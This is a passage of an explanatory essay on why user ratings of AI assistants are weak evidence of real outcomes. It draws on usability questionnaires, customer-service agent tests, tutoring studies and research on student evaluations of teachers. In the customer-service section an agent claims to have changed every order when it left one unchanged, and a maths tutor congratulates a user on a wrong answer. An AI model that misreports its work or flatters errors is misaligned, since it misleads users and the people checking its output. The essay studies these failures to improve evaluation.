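# User ratings and objective outcomes as evidence of how well AI assistants work

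## What a rating measures and which claims it can support

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks when people ask in ordinary language. Schools, employers and public bodies considering buying one will find two kinds of evidence about whether it works. A rating is a user's own judgement of the assistant on a scale, such as how satisfied they were or how useful they found it. An outcome measure is a record of what happened, such as a test score, a finished task or the minutes a job took, and does not depend on the user's opinion of the assistant. Ratings are one kind of self-report, which covers anything people state about their own experience, use, speed or ability. Sales material is full of ratings because they cost much less to collect than outcome measures, but buyers mostly care about outcomes.

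A hypothetical company offers a college a study assistant and reports that its users rate it 4.5 out of 5. The salesperson might conclude that students like the assistant, that they will keep using it, that they finish their work faster, that their work is better, or that they learn more. These are separate claims, and the rating is much stronger evidence for some than for others. They are easy to confuse in a sales meeting because each sounds like a way of saying that the product works.

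| Claim | What the 4.5 contributes | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Students like the assistant | Direct evidence, at least for the students who answered | The rating itself, from a fair sample of students |
| Students will keep using it | Some support, since liking and later use go together loosely | Logs of who still uses it weeks or months later |
| Students finish work faster | Almost nothing | Recorded time on comparable assignments, with and without the assistant |
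| Their work is better | Almost nothing | Marks from graders who do not know which students had the assistant |
| Students learn more | Almost nothing | Tests that students sit without the assistant |

Claims about learning need particular care because a student can write better essays with an assistant without learning anything. Assisted performance is how well a person does while using the assistant, and learning gain is how much the person improves at working without it. A college that pays for a study assistant presumably wants learning gain, but better homework done with the assistant is evidence only of assisted performance.

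Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, measured task success, speed, learning and satisfaction separately in a small experiment. Twelve people carried out four physical tasks, from making tea to applying a tourniquet. Each person did each task three times: with an assistant that spoke to them through a headset, with paper instructions, and with only a short statement of the goal. On first attempts, people succeeded 70 percent of the time with the assistant, 29 percent with paper and 20 percent unaided. They also took longer with the assistant, averaging 187 seconds against 106 unaided. People who had started with the assistant succeeded in 67 percent of their later unaided attempts, though some of that must be practice, since people who had started with paper reached 50 percent. Satisfaction with the assistant averaged 3.0 out of 5.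 All of these figures are rough because there were so few participants, but no one could have inferred the other results from the satisfaction score.

### The common instruments

The 4.5 in the college's case is probably the average of users' answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, to a single question such as "How satisfied were you with the assistant?" Companies differ in how they word the question and when they ask it. Such scores are most useful for tracking a service over time. A drop from 4.5 to 4.1 after an update, for example, is a reason to investigate. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually appear beneath a single answer, so a press rates that answer and not the assistant as a whole, and many users never press either one. Developers use the presses to find bad answers and sometimes to train later versions, but neither the presses nor the satisfaction scores are forecasts of students'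 grades.

Research on technology acceptance, which studies why people adopt or reject new computer systems, produced more careful questionnaires. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced two six-item scales for predicting acceptance, one for perceived usefulness and one for perceived ease of use, because most subjective measures then in use had no known relation to whether people used a system. Users mark how strongly they agree with each item. A typical usefulness item is "Using the system would improve my job performance."

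Davis judged the scales by their correlation with use. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together: 1 means they rise in perfect step, 0 means knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. In one study, perceived usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program. In a second, it correlated 0.85 with how much people predicted they would use one. Both correlations are high, but they compare people's answers with other answers from the same people.

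Davis and colleagues followed 107 users for longer in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). The intentions people stated after a one-hour introduction to a system had a correlation of 0.35 with their use of it 14 weeks later. By the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation between intention and use had risen to 0.63. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so the early intentions accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in later use and the late ones for about 40 percent. If the students who gave the 4.5 rating had just seen a demonstration, their enthusiasm is a poor guide to which of them will still be using the assistant at the end of a college term, roughly 14 weeks later.

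The successor to Davis's model is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight earlier models on data from four organisations, merged them into one, and tested the result in two more organisations. Perceived usefulness reappears there, along with some close relatives, under the name performance expectancy, with items such as "Using the system increases my productivity" and, less predictably, one about the chances of getting a raise. It was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use a system. The full model accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in intention and about half of the variation in use. (The 70 percent depends on letting age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary alter the strength of the other effects. Without those interactions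 it falls to about 30 percent.)

A worker who agrees with a questionnaire item about productivity is reporting a belief about productivity. That is enough for the questionnaire's purpose, because people decide whether to use a system based on what they believe about it. But the item looks like evidence on productivity itself, so a seller can mislead with it without saying anything false. Venkatesh and colleagues wrote that researchers often assumed use would lead to good results, but "this remains to be tested". They asked for studies of whether the systems that users like and use heavily are also a success for the organisation.

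Evaluators of AI assistants have adopted these scales with light editing. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave people UTAUT items before and after they worked with a chatbot, using the future tense the first time and the past tense the second. One of the later items reads "Using this chatbot enabled me to accomplish tasks more quickly". Somebody could have timed the tasks by then, but the answer is still the participant's opinion of how quickly they went.

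The System Usability Scale (SUS) comes from a different tradition, the laboratory testing of office software. *SUS*, a retrospective Brooke wrote more than 25 years after the scale's invention, describes its development at the Digital Equipment Company in the 1980s. Twenty staff members rated two programs, one that everyone agreed was easy to use and one that was nearly impossible to use, on 50 candidate statements. Brooke kept ten whose answers correlated strongly with one another. Half are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and half are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Users mark each statement from 1 to 5. A favourable statement contributes its mark minus 1, an unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its mark, and the evaluator multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. For example, someone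 who marks 4 on every favourable statement and 2 on every unfavourable one scores 75. Brooke wanted a quick measure of how usable people felt a system to be, for comparing one system with another or a new version with the old one.

### Proxies and comparisons

A proxy is something one measures in place of the thing one wants to know. If the college reads the 4.5 as a sign of learning, it is using satisfaction as a proxy for learning. Nearly all measurement involves proxies, including exams, so using one is not a flaw in itself. A proxy is better judged by its construct validity, the degree to which it captures what people say it captures. A measure can have high construct validity for one purpose and very little for another.

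All ten items of the SUS, for example, ask for impressions, and none requires a record of a completed task. Brooke's original definition of usability also covered effectiveness (including whether users can complete their tasks and how good the output is) and efficiency (the resources the tasks take), along with satisfaction. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a review in a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, accepts that the items capture usability as Brooke defined it, which seems generous. The review credits the original publication with only three of thirteen points of good practice, partly because it reported no test of reliability (whether the measure gives consistent results) or validity. Other researchers later ran such tests. Brooke cites correlations of 0.79 and 0.95 between the SUS and two other usability questionnaires.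 These correlations are good evidence that the SUS measures what other usability questionnaires measure, but they don't show whether people finish more work on a system that scores 80 than on one that scores 60. Brooke's later description of the SUS as a measure of subjective perceptions is therefore safer than the claim that it captures everything in the original definition.

Three of the seller's five claims make a comparison, using the words *faster*, *better* and *more*. They compare what happened with the assistant to what would have happened without it. The second outcome is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If a student wrote an essay in three hours with the assistant and someone asks how much time she saved, she has to guess how long the essay would have taken her without it. Her answer is a counterfactual estimate. It may be accurate, but she can't check it against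 her own experience.

A randomised trial gets round this by using other people as the comparison. Chance decides which people or tasks get the assistant, so the groups differ only by luck and by the assistant. The college could draw lots among 200 students, give 100 of them the assistant this term and the other 100 next term, and compare the two groups at the end of this one. If it let students volunteer instead, the keen ones would probably come forward first, and they would have done well anyway. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those one wants to know about. Researchers can also randomise things other than who gets an assistant. Morabito and colleagues randomly assigned 162 people both a language model to work with and a description of a model to read beforehand, which was accurate, too flattering or not flattering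 enough. This let them separate the description's influence from the model's.

### Reading the numbers

Correlations between ratings and outcomes are common in this field, but they can mislead. The familiar problem is that a correlation does not establish a cause. If students who like the assistant get higher marks, the assistant may have helped them, strong students may enjoy it more, or students may feel warmly towards whatever they were using when they did well. A less familiar problem is that a correlation does not show whether the figures are accurate. If every student overstated the time saved by exactly 20 minutes, every estimate would be wrong, but the correlation between estimated and recorded savings would still be 1.

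A base rate is how often something happens in the whole sample, whatever ratings users gave. The seller of an AI assistant might report that 82 percent of satisfied users passed their course, but readers can't interpret that figure without the base rate. If 80 percent of all users passed, knowing that a student was satisfied raises the estimated chance that the student passed from 80 to 82 percent.

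Differences between groups are hard to compare when tests and scales have different lengths, as with half a point on a seven-point scale and four marks in an exam. An effect size makes them comparable by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, people rated their model's intelligence before using it. Those who had read too flattering a description rated it 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had read too modest a description rated it 4.79. Dividing the gap of 0.67 by the standard deviation of about 1.01 gives an effect size of 0.66. On the five-point scale for usefulness and ease, the gap between the same groups was 0.25 and the effect size was 0.43, so the descriptions had changed beliefs about intelligence more than beliefs about usefulness and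 ease. On an exam, an effect size of 0.5 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile, provided the scores follow a bell curve.

Any average from a sample also depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval shows how much. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true average a stated share of the time, usually 95 percent. Suppose the 4.5 came from 40 students whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by the square root of 40 gives 0.13, and roughly twice that on either side of the average gives an interval from 4.25 to 4.75. With 4,000 students, the interval would be from 4.48 to 4.52.

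An interval this narrow leaves little room for luck, because random errors mostly cancel out over many users. These errors push some ratings up and others down for unrelated reasons: one student was tired, another had just had good news, a third clicked the wrong number. Bias pushes ratings in the same direction, so a larger sample does not remove it. Suppose 10,000 students tried the assistant, but 6,000 gave up within a week and never saw the question. If those 6,000 would have rated it 3.0 on average, the average over everyone who tried it would be 3.6. The company's 4.5, with its interval of a few hundredths of a point, would be a very precise estimate, but only for the 4,000 who stayed.

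Collecting thousands of ratings reduces only random error. A buyer should also ask who had the chance to answer, when they answered and what they had been told beforehand, because each of these can shift thousands of answers in the same direction.

### Where ratings earn their place

Ratings are still useful, partly because they take less time and fewer people than objective measures. Brooke's laboratory sessions lasted 25 to 30 minutes, including briefing and debriefing, which left very little time for objective measures but enough for the ten tick-box items of the System Usability Scale (SUS). Brooke cites research by Tullis and Stetson that found the SUS gives reliable results with as few as 8 to 12 users, whereas a randomised trial of learning may need hundreds of students and a whole term. Ratings also make it possible to compare products that are used for different tasks. People can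 say how satisfied they were with a banking website or a programming tool, but there is no common task on which to time both.

Ratings also reveal faults. In the headset experiment by Bellos and colleagues, users gave their lowest mark, 2.67 out of 5, to the relevance of the assistant's replies, which gave the designers something specific to improve. A thumbs-down on a particular answer is even more useful, because a developer can read that conversation and see what went wrong. A single overall score is much less helpful. Brooke never meant the SUS to diagnose problems, and when a system scored badly, the team went back to the video tapes to find out why.

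Low ratings also matter because people tend to stop using a tool they dislike when use is voluntary, and students cannot learn from an assistant they do not use. A low rating from a fair sample is therefore a legitimate reason for the college to hesitate, though a high rating would not be enough reason to go ahead. This reasoning is weaker where use is required.

Sometimes the user's experience is itself the goal. Brooke had earlier worked on displays for industrial plant operators and decision support for doctors, where users' opinions mattered little compared with reaching correct conclusions with few mistakes. With office software, a reputation for being hard to use raised support costs and put buyers off, so how people felt about it was itself an outcome. The college may likewise want students to feel less embarrassed about asking elementary questions late at night. Asking students is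 the right way to measure this, because they know best how embarrassed they feel. But to find out whether the assistant made them less embarrassed, the college would also have to put the same question to students who did not get it.

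## Testing whether satisfied users were actually helped

The college can test whether students' ratings of the study assistant reflect how well the students did by checking what happened in some of the rated sessions and comparing the results with the ratings. Evaluators easily skip this step when they treat the rating as the goal. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to predict how satisfied people are with the AI summaries above search results. They note that search researchers widely regard satisfaction as the "gold standard" for evaluation, and they define it as the user's perceived fulfilment of a need for information. Someone who reads a fluent but wrong summary may well perceive the need as fulfilled, so evaluators need a separate check to find out how often users' perceptions are mistaken.

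### The calculation

The test needs a rating and an outcome measure from the same sessions. If the average rating comes from one month and the pass rate from another, the evaluator cannot tell whether the satisfied students were the ones who passed.

1. Record an outcome for every session in the sample, such as whether the student's final answer was right. Whoever checks the outcomes should not see the ratings.
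2. Compute the correlation between ratings and outcomes, counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0.
3. Choose a cut-off for "satisfied" before looking at the outcomes, say 4 out of 5, and find the share of satisfied sessions that failed.
4. Compare that share with the base rate, which here is the share of all sessions that failed, and with the failure rate among the less satisfied sessions.

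If ratings carry information about success, satisfied sessions should fail less often than sessions in general.

Comparing satisfied sessions with less satisfied ones matters most when nearly all users are satisfied. Suppose students were satisfied in 950 of 1,000 sessions, and 300 sessions failed, including all 50 of the unsatisfied ones. Every low rating then marked a real failure, so the college should take each one seriously. Looking only at the satisfied sessions would make the ratings seem nearly useless, because 250 of those 950 sessions failed, or 26 percent, which is not far below the overall rate of 30 percent.

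The correlation is also worth computing because a cut-off treats a 4 and a 5 as the same answer. The college should also check the outcomes of some sessions that nobody rated. If those failed much more often than the rated sessions, the rated sessions are a poor guide to the rest.

### Satisfied customers whose requests failed

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, ran this test on AI agents for customer service. An agent is an assistant that can take actions as well as talk, in this case by changing orders and bookings in a company's database. Three people each read the same 150 conversations between customers and agents and rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they would have felt. They did not know which agents had succeeded. A program settled that, mostly by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should have been in. Counting a conversation as satisfied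 when its combined rating was at least 5 gives these figures:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Less satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Learning that the raters were satisfied does not change the odds that a particular request succeeded, so the ratings carry no information about success. The 57.5 percent is alarming, but it mainly reflects how often these agents failed. The ratings would have been just as uninformative if both figures had been 5 percent.

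With only 40 satisfied conversations, sampling error alone could move the gap between satisfied and less satisfied conversations by about 18 percentage points in either direction, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. The correlation is firmer evidence because it uses the exact value of all 150 ratings. It was −0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01. Anyone relying on these ratings would need a positive correlation, and the interval includes almost no positive values.

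Besides satisfaction, the raters scored each conversation for respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would come back, but none of these four scores had a correlation with success above 0.09. Of the conversations that scored at least 5 for perceived helpfulness, 63 percent had failed. All five scores rose and fell together, so the raters were probably recording their general impression of the conversation each time.

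One conversation shows how a failure can escape notice. A customer asked an online shop to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent said it had done so, and the raters gave the conversation 5.5. In fact the agent had left one order unchanged, which a reader could not have discovered from the text. The check was also strict, counting the conversation as a failure even though the agent got 12 of its 13 actions right. In some of the 86 failures, a real customer might therefore have got most of what they wanted.

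### A judge that could see the actions

Bodhwani and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, a common and cheap substitute for human raters. The judge saw the customer's request and every action the agent took. It was told to give more weight to following company rules and completing the task than to politeness. Across about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, 40.2 percent failed. The failure rate was 20.0 percent among the 1,460 conversations that the judge scored highly and just over half among the rest, so the score does help predict failure.

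Comparing the judge's 20.0 percent with the human raters' 57.5 percent makes the judge look better than it should, though, because the figures come from different sets of conversations. The original 150 included conversations from agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired, while the larger set came from 25 agents that were working normally. On the original 150, the conversations that the judge scored highly failed 47.6 percent of the time, against a base rate of 57.3 percent. That is better than the human raters' result, but far from half the base rate.

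It is also unclear why the judge did better. Bodhwani and colleagues credit its access to the evidence, and the T-shirt case makes that plausible. But the judge was also answering a different question from the human raters, who were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. People who follow such instructions will produce ratings with little connection to success. A cleaner comparison would be to have people guess whether the task had succeeded, with only half of them shown the agent's actions.

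### How far the result reaches

Language models played the customers in these conversations, as six kinds of person ranging from courteous to rude, so nobody had a real order at stake. The raters had only read the conversations, and readers can be a poor substitute for users. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, had three people read 100 conversations between real users and a cooking and DIY assistant, and rate each one from the user's point of view. The readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. Real customers' ratings might therefore have followed success more or less closely than the panel's did.

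Results also varied by domain. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model play the customer and rate only how each conversation in the larger set felt. Among the conversations it found satisfying, 24 percent of those about retail and 62 percent of those about airline bookings had failed. They also looked at maths tutoring sessions that real users had rated. Of 31 sessions rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended in a wrong answer. In one, which the user rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked through how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times, and congratulated the user on reaching 165, when the correct answer is 330.

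These percentages are hard to interpret without a base rate for each domain. If 62 percent of all airline conversations failed, the ratings there were uninformative, but if 80 percent failed, they were fairly useful. Bodhwani and colleagues compare the failure rate for the maths sessions with a fixed ceiling of 20 percent, which shows that highly rated sessions often went wrong but not that the ratings were uninformative.

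### Ranking systems versus judging single sessions

Evaluators often want a score to help them choose between assistants, and a measure can be much better or worse at that than at judging single sessions. For each of the 25 agents, Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the action-seeing judge's scores over roughly 150 conversations and compared the averages with the agents' success rates. The correlation was 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher in fewer than 1 percent of pairs. When the rates were closer, it did so in 31 percent of pairs (27 of 87), compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The same agents recur in many pairs, so the confidence interval for the 31 percent figure is wide, from 12 to 50 percent.

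A judge can make frequent errors even though its average scores correlate highly with success, because those scores also depend on other things, such as the judge's preference for a certain style. Suppose that having this style raises an agent's score as much as 5 extra percentage points of success would. An agent that succeeds 77 percent of the time could then outscore one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, but an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time could not. The 25 agents differed widely in success, so many pairs were easy to rank, and these pairs produced the high correlation. When Bodhwani and colleagues tried four judges on only the 11 best agents, the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.51.

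Averaging the four judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31 percent, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The error rate fell to about 15 percent when no choice was made between agents whose scores were too close to separate from chance, but this left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

Success rates are also unreliable for ranking assistants that perform similarly. The main judge ranked GPT-5.4 second and Claude Opus 4.6 sixth, although GPT-5.4 succeeded in 77 percent of its conversations and Opus 4.6 in 84 percent. This mismatch doesn't prove the judge wrong, because each rate could easily be off by 3 points or more, and chance could account for the whole 7-point gap.

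Averaging can also make scores useful for comparing agents when they are useless for judging single conversations. In random pairs of one successful and one failed conversation from the larger set, the language model that rated only how conversations felt gave the successful one the higher score 49 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet its average scores put the better agent first in about 90 percent of the pairs of agents that were far apart. Much of the variation in single ratings probably comes from the customers. In another part of the study, anxious and sceptical customers had equal success rates, but this model's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Such differences even out over 150 conversations.

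The college may find that average ratings separate a good study assistant from a terrible one. But its two finalists will probably be close in quality, and a seller's figure for how well a score ranks assistants in general will be little help in choosing between them.

### People who rated their own sessions

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowChat, a collection of conversations rated by the people who had used the assistant. In the maths part, 123 people recruited online each worked on three competition problems with AI tutors. They took a test before and after each session, then rated the overall quality of the interaction from 1 to 10. Each person's learning gain was calculated as a share of the marks still available after the first test. The correlation between learning gain and ratings was −0.27, so people who gave higher ratings tended to have learned less. The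 relationship is weak, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation, but high ratings would have been a poor way to identify the people who had learned most.

The negative correlation is partly due to the mix of students. Advanced students gave higher ratings and had little left to learn, which produces a negative correlation even if no student's rating is related to their own progress. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at each level separately and found correlations of −0.21 for novices, −0.36 for intermediate students and −0.06 for advanced ones. Only the intermediate correlation is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

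The analysis also compares different people, some of whom give higher ratings than others, so it does not show that any given person learned less in the sessions they liked more. An evaluator who has several sessions from each person can test this by comparing each session with that person's own average. Easier sessions may feel better and teach less, but the safer conclusion from this evidence is that high ratings did not identify the people who learned.

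Ferreira and colleagues found that ratings rose with task progress in a much larger set of real conversations. Their cooking and DIY assistant was available to Alexa users across the United States and had about 30,000 conversations of at least three turns over 12 months. Users rated just over 5,000 of these from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.05 from people who never started a task, 3.84 from those who started one, and 4.17 from those who finished, as we would expect if ratings reflect how much the assistant helped.

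However, the correlations behind those averages are small. Starting a task, finishing it and progress through it each correlated with the rating at about 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Individual ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so people who had got equally far disagreed a great deal. "Finished" means only that the conversation reached its last stage, and nobody checked whether the task itself had succeeded. People who liked the assistant may also have stayed with it longer, in which case satisfaction led to completion rather than the reverse. Five out of six conversations have no rating. The study is still good evidence that ratings and progress can rise together, because its users chose their own tasks and were not paid for their ratings.

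### Evidence from teaching

Colleges have run a version of this test on their own teachers for decades. Nearly all colleges in North America ask students to rate their instructors, and many use the ratings in decisions about pay and promotion, on the assumption that students learn more from the teachers they rate highly. The best test uses a course taught in many sections, where different instructors teach the same syllabus and every student takes the same final exam. Researchers then correlate each section's average rating with its average exam score. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined dozens of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which reviewers and teaching handbooks went on to cite as proof that ratings measure teaching quality.

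Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that small studies had inflated the figure. With only five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Journals prefer significant results, so the small studies they publish tend to report large correlations. Two five-section studies from 1953 found correlations of 0.90 and −0.80, so studies this small are weak evidence. When Uttl and colleagues kept only Cohen's studies with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27. In the data from a 2009 review, the same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.33 to −0.02. Their own meta-analysis of all the studies they could find showed no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

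Where the correlation falls between zero and 0.27 is debatable, but even 0.27 would mean that ratings account for only about 7 percent of the variation in exam scores between sections. Colleges have made decisions about people's careers based on these ratings.

The number of course sections matters much more than the number of students in them, and the same reasoning applies to AI assistants. If a college compares average ratings with average exam marks for five study assistants, it has only five data points, even if thousands of students used them.

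### Evidence from software usability

Software researchers have had a similar dispute. Nielsen and Levy reviewed 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of cases, users preferred the system on which they performed best. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data from 73 studies and found a much weaker relationship. In the 39 studies that measured both satisfaction and effectiveness (such as error rates and completed tasks), the average correlation was 0.16. It was positive in 86 percent of those studies, so the relationship seems real, but it is slight. Where studies recorded both preferences and errors, the error rate was about 13 percent with the interface people preferred and 18 percent with the one they did not.

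Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, replied with data from 90 usability tests, in which correlations between the most common measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. Much of the disagreement comes from when users gave their ratings. Sauro and Lewis found these high correlations in ratings of individual tasks, and the correlations weakened when a single rating covered the whole test. In most of the studies that Hornbæk and Law collected, users filled in a questionnaire only once or twice. If a student rates the assistant straight after each problem, the college can check each rating against the result on that problem, but a rating given at the end of term averages dozens of sessions from memory and has no single outcome to compare it with.

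### When ratings track outcomes

A satisfaction rating can reflect an outcome only if the user has some idea of the outcome when giving it, and people often don't. In six of the studies in Hornbæk and Law's collection, participants reported how well they had done on their tasks. The average correlation between their reports and their actual success was 0.22, which was not distinguishable from zero.

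Two of the impaired agents that Bodhwani and colleagues tested failed to complete a single request, but human raters scored them differently. One had such a tight limit on output length that its replies broke off partway, and its average rating was 2.7 out of 7. The other wrote normal replies but ran out of turns before it could change anything in the database. Its average was 4.6, higher than that of any of the three best-functioning versions. Each average rests on only a dozen or so conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the raters seem to have marked down the first agent for its broken-off replies and missed the second agent's failure because they couldn't see it.

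This probably explains much of the difference between the cooking assistant and the maths tutors. Someone who asks for a lasagne recipe and doesn't get one knows it immediately, and the lowest ratings in the study by Ferreira and colleagues came from people who never started a task. The student who accepted 165 as the number of passes had no such warning. Ratings should be better evidence of whether a programming assistant helped, if the user runs its code right away, than of whether a research assistant helped, if the user never looks up its references.

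Before collecting any data, the college can ask which failures a student would notice before rating the session. Students notice when the assistant crashes or misunderstands the question, but they are much less likely to notice that an explanation was subtly wrong or that they will be unable to solve the next problem alone. The college most needs to know about these less visible failures, but students who haven't noticed them have no reason to give a lower rating.

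## Finding out whether expectations or ease raised a rating

Students who cannot tell whether the study assistant gave them a wrong answer still have to rate it. Their expectations of the assistant and how little effort it required can both raise that rating. Because these effects are biases, collecting more ratings will not remove them, but an evaluator can measure each one by deliberately varying expectations or effort separately while keeping the assistant the same.

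### One model under three descriptions

Morabito and colleagues varied people's expectations by giving them accurate, too flattering or too modest descriptions of the language model they would use. The experiment included a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each description was a web page that gave a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The too flattering pages described a stronger model from the same family, and the too modest pages described a weaker one. For example, some people who used GPT-3.5 had read a page about GPT-5. A third of the 162 participants got each kind of page.

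The participants then did three tasks with their model. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message to an employer about a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. A language model scored the results.

The quality of the work depended on the real model. Each step up in the model, such as from weak to middling, raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, had an estimated effect of 0.14, which chance could easily produce. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about −0.11 to 0.38, so a small effect on quality remains possible.

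Impressions did depend on the description. Before anyone had used a model, underselling accounted for most of the difference in perceived intelligence. People who read an accurate page rated their model's intelligence 5.33 out of 7, which was 0.13 below the oversold group and 0.54 above the undersold group. Overselling accounted for more of the gap in usefulness and ease. By the end of the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered their ratings and the undersold group had raised theirs, but a gap remained.

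The oversold group still had the better impression, even though most of its members had used weaker models. No page could oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so two-thirds of the oversold group had one of the weakest models, and two-thirds of the undersold group had one of the strongest. However, Morabito and colleagues report no statistical test of the remaining gap, and the experiment lasted only one session, so the gap might close over weeks of use.

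After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. They also rated their confidence in doing the task with the model, both before and after it. The table shows how strongly each of these measures correlated with the change in each participant's ratings.

| | Change in perceived usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
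| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The result in the top row is partly to be expected, because saying that a model exceeded expectations is close to saying that one's impression of it improved. The bottom row is less conclusive than it looks, because the quality scores were noisy. Three people also rated a sample of the work, and the language model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with theirs. The three raters agreed no better with one another. Noise weakens correlations, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest link between quality and impressions.

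The study also had only nine people for each of the 18 combinations of real and described model, too few to show whether overselling works differently for a particular model. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work, and someone who makes many comparisons will get a few small p-values by luck. The gap in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009) and the effect of the real model on quality (p = 0.0006) would remain significant after any ordinary correction, but the gap in perceived usefulness and ease before use (p = 0.029) might not.

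Expectations can lead people to report a benefit even when there is no real assistant. This resembles the placebo effect in medicine, an improvement that patients experience because they expect a treatment to work. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which people overestimated how much a sham AI system had helped them. If users would say that a fake assistant had helped, their saying so about a real one is weak evidence that it did.

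### Hiding or randomising the description

The college can run its own version of this experiment without deceiving anyone, because two descriptions of a product can both be true. Suppose it is choosing between assistants A and B. It divides 200 students by lot into four groups of 50. Two groups get A and two get B, and within each pair one group reads the seller's brochure while the other reads a single plain sentence. The average ratings might come out like this:

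| | Seller's brochure | Plain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Assistant B | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The brochure accounts for a difference of 0.4 points in the ratings, and the choice of assistant for only 0.1. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, each of these differences could be off by about 0.22 in either direction. The college could therefore be fairly sure that the brochure raised ratings, but it could not say which assistant students preferred. If it had given A with the brochure and B with the plain sentence, it would have seen ratings of 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B and concluded that students clearly preferred A.

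The college should also record an outcome measure for all four groups, because a description can change how people work. On the initials task, Morabito and colleagues found that the oversold group sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and handed in phrases closer to the model's wording than the undersold group, though some of this may be because the oversold group had weaker models. If a brochure raises ratings but not marks, it has only made students think better of the assistant. If marks rise too, the students' enthusiasm may have helped their work.

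As a simpler check, the college could hide the products' names and present both as "the study assistant", with the same screen and introduction. This removes the effect of reputation only if students can't recognise the product from its replies. Students would still have expectations of AI in general, which matter little when comparing two assistants but a great deal when comparing an assistant with a textbook.

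If it is too late for either, the evaluator can still ask new users, before they start, what they expect, and then compare ratings among people with similar expectations. This evidence is weaker because the expectations were not assigned at random, and students who expect a lot from an assistant probably differ from the rest in other ways.

### When an easy session feels like a good one

People judge how well they understand something partly by how easily they can read or follow it. Psychologists call this ease fluency. It is often a fair guide, since familiar material is easier to follow, but a well-written explanation can read easily even to someone who couldn't reproduce it. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations that came with AI answers. Longer explanations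 made the 301 participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The best-known evidence on effort comes from teaching. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues had heard students complain that they learned less in active classes, where students work on problems themselves, than in lectures. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* describes how they tested this. They randomly split a Harvard physics course into two groups and, for one class, gave one group an active class and the other a lecture. At the next class, on a different topic, the groups swapped. Because each student experienced both methods, having more generous raters in one group would not favour either method.

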